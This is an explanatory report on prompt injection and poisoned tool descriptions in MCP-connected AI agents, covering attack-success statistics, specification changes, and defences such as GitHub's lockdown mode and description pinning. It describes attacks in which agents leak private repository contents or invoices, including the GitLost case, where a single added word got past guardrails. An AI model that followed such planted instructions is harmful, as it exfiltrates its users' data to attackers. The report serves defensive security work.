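The newest results are much better for some models. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests in July 2026:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
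| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 tests, citing the poisoned description. It refused far more often than any model in *MCPTox*. Fischer's statement was therefore fair for the models of May 2025 but is too sweeping for the best models of 2026. Mistral's newer model, however, did about twice as badly as its predecessor.

Two other studies are less encouraging. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reported that attacks using poisoned descriptions succeeded more than 82% of the time on most of the models it tested, and found that simple guardrails could be counterproductive. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) examined a related standard through which web pages offer tools to agents. Attacks that depended on a description's wording mostly became weaker or stayed level on newer models, but two that depended simply on a malicious tool being present still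 worked 94% and 100% of the time on average.

These results are hard to reconcile exactly because the studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success. Shaikh and Montaruli used a fixed set of attack texts, and an attacker who tailored the text to Claude Fable 5 might succeed more than 0.4% of the time. Willison said in his August talk that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". The choice of model matters a lot to an individual user, but MCP has to work with every model, including those that fail almost half the time.

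### Agents that can do less

*Design Patterns*, published in June 2025, assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled. Fischer and Beurer-Kellner are both authors, listed under Invariant Labs, and their co-authors include researchers from ETH Zurich, Google and IBM. Fischer endorsed the paper's ideas, but because the names are in alphabetical order, we can't tell from the paper which ideas were his.

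"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections", by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes six ways to build agents. Its central rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". In the simplest pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, called plan-then-execute, the model chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, but it cannot add another tool call or change the recipient.

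The dual LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed in 2023, uses two models. One plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. The other reads that text but has no tools, and ordinary software passes along its results as named variables whose contents the first model cannot read. The remaining patterns include having the model write a complete program in advance, and giving each document to a separate model that may return only a simple answer, such as yes or no.

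A fixed plan could have stopped Invariant's GitHub attack, because the planted issue could not have added a step to open the private repositories. But the owner had asked Claude to address the issues, and it is difficult to plan a fix for a bug before reading the report. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledged this kind of trade-off. In their safest design for a coding agent, a quarantined model reduces outside documentation to a strict list of functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. The agent that writes the code never sees the explanations or examples, which are often the most useful part.

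The patterns also don't remove the need to check tool descriptions. A planning model relies on tool descriptions to make its plan, so a poisoned description can corrupt the plan before any of these protections apply.

Willison called the central rule "rock solid advice" and the paper one of his favourites on prompt injection. The paper builds on his own proposal, so he had some stake in it, but its reasoning holds up well without his endorsement. The rule's main drawback is how much people must give up to follow it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues thought general-purpose agents built on current language models were unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, and advised developers to build agents for specific applications instead. MCP makes it easy to do the opposite, because it lets users connect almost any tool to the same agent.

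## What changed in MCP clients, servers and the specification?

Between June 2025 and July 2026, MCP's maintainers published three revisions of the specification, and GitHub added three protections to its server. Only one of these six changes, GitHub's lockdown mode, was designed to keep issues filed by outsiders away from the agent, and users have to switch it on. The changes followed Invariant Labs' findings, but none of the announcements credited the company or showed that its findings caused the changes.

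### Three revisions of the specification

Most of the security work in the specification concerned authorization, meaning control over which programs may use which accounts. MCP relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue a program an access token for a user's account without the user giving the program their password.

| Revision | Authorization and security guidance | Changes affecting tools |
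|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must say which server a token is for; new page of security best practices | Structured tool results; servers can ask the user for information during a task |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients can ask for further permissions as they need them; updated best practices | Guidance on tool names; icons for tools |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must keep credentials from different authorization servers separate | Tool lists may not vary by connection; servers must send caching hints |

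Model Context Protocol's June 2025 changelog says the token rule is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. The rule protects against a real attack, but not the one in Invariant's shadowing experiment, where the malicious server didn't need a token for the user's email because the agent sent the message through the trusted email server. Willison had wanted the "SHOULD" on human approval to be treated as a "MUST". The same changelog does change one "SHOULD" to a "MUST", but in a requirement about how a connection starts and ends.

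The November change to permissions might have been more useful against the GitHub attack. It lets users consent to permissions in stages (Model Context Protocol, 2025), so an agent could start with access to public repositories and ask for more only when it tried to open a private one. That request might have alerted the owner, if GitHub's permissions and the client both supported staged consent.

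The guidance on tool names addresses a simpler problem than shadowing. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) advises clients to distinguish between tools with the same name on different servers, for example by prefixing the name with a server identifier. Invariant's addition tool already had a unique name, and a prefix would not have removed the false rule in its description.

Much of the official Model Context Protocol page on security best practices also concerns OAuth. In its section on confused deputies, the deputy is a server that passes requests to another company's service, and the attacker exploits a user's earlier consent to obtain an authorization code. This differs from the problem of a stranger's text misleading a model.

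One rule on that page addresses a problem similar to the hidden text Invariant complained about. A client that offers one-click installation of a local server must show the exact command it will run, "without truncation", and get the user's approval. For tool calls, where Cursor had kept the stolen data out of the user's view, the specification still only recommends that clients show the inputs before sending them.

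### Do stable tool lists stop rug pulls?

The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol. Under the new rules, a server's list of tools can change over time, but it must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of an earlier request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires servers to specify how long a client may treat the list as fresh and whether different users may share a stored copy.

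The maintainers made these changes for performance. In their release post, they described removing sessions as one of the features developers had requested most, because developers wanted more reliable servers that could handle more traffic (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) explained that clients defined sessions differently. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop clients kept one open for as long as the application ran. Because a server's list could differ between sessions, an agent that started many helper agents had to fetch every server's list again for each helper. On security, Alexander discussed leaked identifiers but not poisoned descriptions.

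The rule against varying lists now forbids a server from showing a harmless list to a security scanner and a poisoned one to the user who connects next. But a malicious server can break the rule, and a client usually can't see what the server sent to anyone else. The specification also allows lists to vary with the user's authorization, so that people see only the tools they have permission to use. A scanner logged in to one account could therefore receive harmless descriptions while a victim on another account received poisoned ones.

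The specification still lets a server change its tool descriptions over time, which is how an ordinary rug pull works. In Invariant's WhatsApp experiment, the server did not replace the description until its second launch, and a client would have difficulty distinguishing that change from a software update.

The caching hints do not prevent this either. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls the time limit "a freshness hint, not a guarantee", and servers may change their tools before it expires. An attacker who wants a quick change can set the limit to zero, which marks the list as already out of date. A longer limit might delay the attack, but when it expires, after five minutes in the specification's example, the client fetches the new list, and no rule requires it to ask the user to approve the new text. McCaffrey's *TTL for List Results* (2026) considers a malicious server, but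 only one that sets too long a limit and leaves clients with old data.

The revision does make rug pulls easier to detect for a client that already pins descriptions. Servers should now return their tools in a consistent order, so a hash of the whole list won't change just because the order did. They also can no longer reveal new tools in response to an earlier call, as a database server could once do after the user connected to a database, so there are fewer innocent reasons for a list to change during a conversation. But the client still has to compare the old and new versions, which none of the set-ups in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests did.

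Whether a server is local or remote probably matters more than these rules. Schneider pointed out in *Why MCP security is different* that the operator of a remote server can change its descriptions at any time, while a local server normally changes only when the user installs an update. The update gives the user a chance to check the new text, although Schneider thought few people did.

The security company Akamai judged that the July revision removed some older risks, including session hijacking, but left developers to build critical security boundaries themselves. Developers also seem to have been left to secure tool descriptions themselves.

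The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, as updated on 16 November, contains no plan to pin or sign tool descriptions, and it doesn't list SEP-1913, the proposal to label untrusted and sensitive data. Its security priorities are giving agents their own identities and making stolen tokens harder to use. In August 2026, a Model Context Protocol post on the new roadmap acknowledged that most of the security work in the previous cycle had been on authorization. The next specification is scheduled for 30 March 2027. The maintainers say unlisted work may still get in, but listed priorities get faster review.

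Two of the planned features could affect rug pulls. The maintainers want to add ETags, short version markers that change when content changes. These would make caching more precise, but a client would still need its own hash because a malicious server would choose its own markers. The maintainers also want servers to reveal tools gradually as a conversation develops, because long lists are expensive and make models worse at choosing tools. This could make pinning harder, since the user would not see all the tool descriptions at the start.

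### What GitHub changed in its server

On 13 August 2025, eleven weeks after Invariant's report on GitHub's MCP server, GitHub announced that the remote version would scan the inputs of tool calls involving public repositories. If the scan finds a secret such as a password or access token, the server blocks the call by default and usually offers the user a way to proceed. GitHub said it added the scan because a prompt injection in a public issue could trick an agent into pasting credentials into a tool call.

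This feature would not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, because the private details that the agent leaked, such as a salary, do not look like credentials. GitHub warned that the feature would not stop leaks of other kinds of data.

On 10 December 2025, GitHub announced two further protections. The first, content sanitisation, is on by default. Before the server passes an issue or pull request to the model, it removes invisible Unicode characters, unsafe HTML and text hidden in the markers around blocks of code. In GitHub's example, the hidden text is an instruction to list the user's private repositories, which is very similar to the instruction in Invariant's issue. But Invariant's issue was in plain, visible English, so the filter would not have removed it. Sanitisation is still useful because an owner who reads an issue before giving it to an agent can be more confident that the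 agent will see the same text.

Lockdown mode, the other December change, deals with the attack more directly. In public repositories, it withholds content written by anyone without push access (permission to change the code). The server returns an error if an agent tries to read an outsider's issue, and it omits outsiders' comments. A user had proposed almost the same filter by the time DevClass covered the attack in May 2025, when the server was a preview at version 0.4.0. GitHub mentioned neither that proposal nor Invariant in its announcement.

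With lockdown mode on, the agent in Invariant's demonstration should not have received the attacker's instructions. This is less certain for the first version of the mode, because GitHub's list of affected tools included those that read a single issue and its comments, but not the tool that lists a repository's issues.

The larger problem is that many people want an agent specifically to handle issues from strangers. GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs AI agents automatically on a repository, uses issue triage as an example of a task that an attacker could hijack without the lockdown filter. The same page lists triage, spam detection and planning work from an issue's content among the "safe use cases" for turning lockdown off, though it says such workflows should have other safety controls. The owner in Invariant's demonstration had asked for something very similar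 to triage, so the people most exposed to the attack have the strongest reason to leave lockdown off.

Lockdown mode also had faults. One is listed as CVE-2026-48529 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) gives the publication date as 26 June 2026 and rates the severity as medium, at 6.0 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail*, the fault affected versions from 0.22.0 until 1.1.2.

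The flaw appeared when several people used one copy of the server over the web. The server decided whose content to trust by looking up who had access to each repository. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, it made every lookup with the credentials of whoever had connected first, even when answering someone else. The first user might see different repositories and collaborators, so the server could wrongly trust an outsider and pass a malicious issue to the model. If the first user's token expired, the checks failed for everybody until an administrator restarted the server. Anyone running a copy only for themselves, as Invariant's researchers apparently did, would not have had this problem.

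Aikido, another security company, recorded a separate flaw in lockdown mode and rated it high risk. The server's check for push access could give the wrong result, again letting an outsider's text through. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 1.0.3. Both flaws were ordinary programming mistakes. Lockdown mode has an advantage here over asking a model to ignore suspicious text, because developers can find and correct an error in an access check.

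### What clients ask the user to approve

Cursor made the clearest client change, but it followed a report from Check Point Research, not Invariant Labs. On 16 July 2025, Check Point told Cursor about the flaw now known as CVE-2025-54136. Cursor asked users to approve an MCP server when it first appeared in a project's configuration file, but tied that approval to the server's name. An attacker who could edit a shared project could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change the command that started it. Cursor would run the new command without asking again.

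Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Check Point found that any change to a server's entry in the file, even an added space, now triggered a new request for approval. Cursor's release notes did not mention the vulnerability.

This rug pull differed from the kind Invariant had described in April. The configuration file specifies which program Cursor starts or which address it contacts, but the server supplies the tool descriptions after Cursor connects. A remote server can change its descriptions without any change to the file, so the new check would not detect it.

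VS Code similarly asks users to confirm that they trust a server when they first start it and again after its configuration changes. Claude Code asks for approval before it uses a server added by a project's shared configuration file. These checks help users decide which programs to run, but none of them amounts to approving a particular version of a tool description.

Cursor and Anthropic do not appear to have published a direct response to Invariant's April notice, or to have announced that their clients ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. They may have made smaller, unannounced changes. Tests by Huang and colleagues in 2026 suggest that any improvement was incomplete, since Claude Desktop users still had to scroll sideways to read long inputs.

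Users on Cursor's forum complained that when a server announced a change to its tools during a session, Cursor ignored the notice until the user restarted. If they were right, this might accidentally delay a rug pull, but the new malicious description would still take effect after the restart. The delay would not have affected Invariant's WhatsApp server, which waited for a restart anyway.

### Tools that pin descriptions

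Other companies built the missing check as separate software. Invariant released its scanner, MCP-Scan, on 11 April 2025. It reads the configuration files of clients such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, connects to the servers listed there and retrieves their tool descriptions. It looks for planted instructions, partly by sending the descriptions to Invariant's service, and stores a hash of each tool so that the next scan can report any change.

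If a server changes a description after a scan, the user won't find out until the next one, and by then the agent may have followed the new text. Invariant later added a mode that checks traffic between the client and its servers as it passes.

Trail of Bits released mcp-context-protector in July 2025 to defend against line jumping, its name for tool poisoning. The program sits between the client and the server. The user reviews the server's instructions, tool descriptions and input formats once, and the program blocks any part that later changes until the user approves it. Like all pinning, this depends on the first review. Because the program handles every message, it can stop a rug pull before the model reads the new description, which a periodic scan cannot do. It can also scan tool results for prompt injection, and it makes visible the control characters that can hide text in a terminal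 window.

Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a similar intermediary, also uses a hash of each tool's description and input format to detect rug pulls. The method takes few resources to run, but somebody has to review the alerts. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives the example of a routine update in which a maintainer rewords three descriptions and triggers three alerts that look exactly like an attack. It recommends matching alerts to known software updates instead of suppressing the alerts. That would reduce the work, although an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account could put the poisoned text in an official update.

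### The same attacks in 2026

On 30 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) warned companies about poisoned tool descriptions and credited Invariant with first disclosing the technique in April 2025. In Microsoft's example, an agent that helps a finance team with invoices uses an outside company's server to check suppliers' bank details. The team approved that server without a separate security review.

A developer then changes the tool's description but not its name or the summary users see. The new description includes instructions for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next request, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary to the outside server, which returns a normal-looking answer and passes the data to the attacker.

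This is the same rug pull attack that Invariant described fifteen months earlier, now in an office setting. Microsoft wrote that in some configurations a changed tool description takes effect without a new approval. It advised companies to review description changes as carefully as changes to an agent's own instructions, and to turn off the setting that lets an agent use all of a server's tools.

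Microsoft also reported that attackers had used such techniques in 2026 against a growing range of business agents. It gave no number of cases, named no victims, and recommended several of its own security products as the remedy. The warning is good evidence that the weakness still existed in commercial products, but it doesn't show how often attackers exploited it.

A week later, the security company Noma published GitLost, an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows that closely resembled Invariant's GitHub demonstration. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow that Noma tested. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. It then read the issue's title and text, and could reply with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, so it had all three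 parts of the lethal trifecta.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a vice-president of sales. The issue included a question about the contents of a README file (a project's introductory document) in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted it in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the researchers got past them by adding the word "Additionally" to the request.

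GitLost required even less action from the victim than Invariant's attack. In 2025 the owner had to ask Claude to look at the issues and, by default, could refuse each tool call. In 2026 the workflow ran automatically once the issue had an assignee. Secret scanning looks for credentials, which an ordinary README does not contain, and sanitisation does not remove a request written in visible text. Lockdown mode should have withheld the issue, but a workflow meant to answer outsiders could not work with lockdown on.

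Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) called the workflow misconfigured, which is a fair point in GitHub's defence. An agent that answers questions on a public project rarely needs to read the organisation's private repositories, and it could not have leaked the file without that access. Invariant had already recommended narrow permissions in May 2025. Noma suggested that GitHub add a warning to its documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not done so when The Next Web covered the attack, and it did not respond to questions from the news site The Register.
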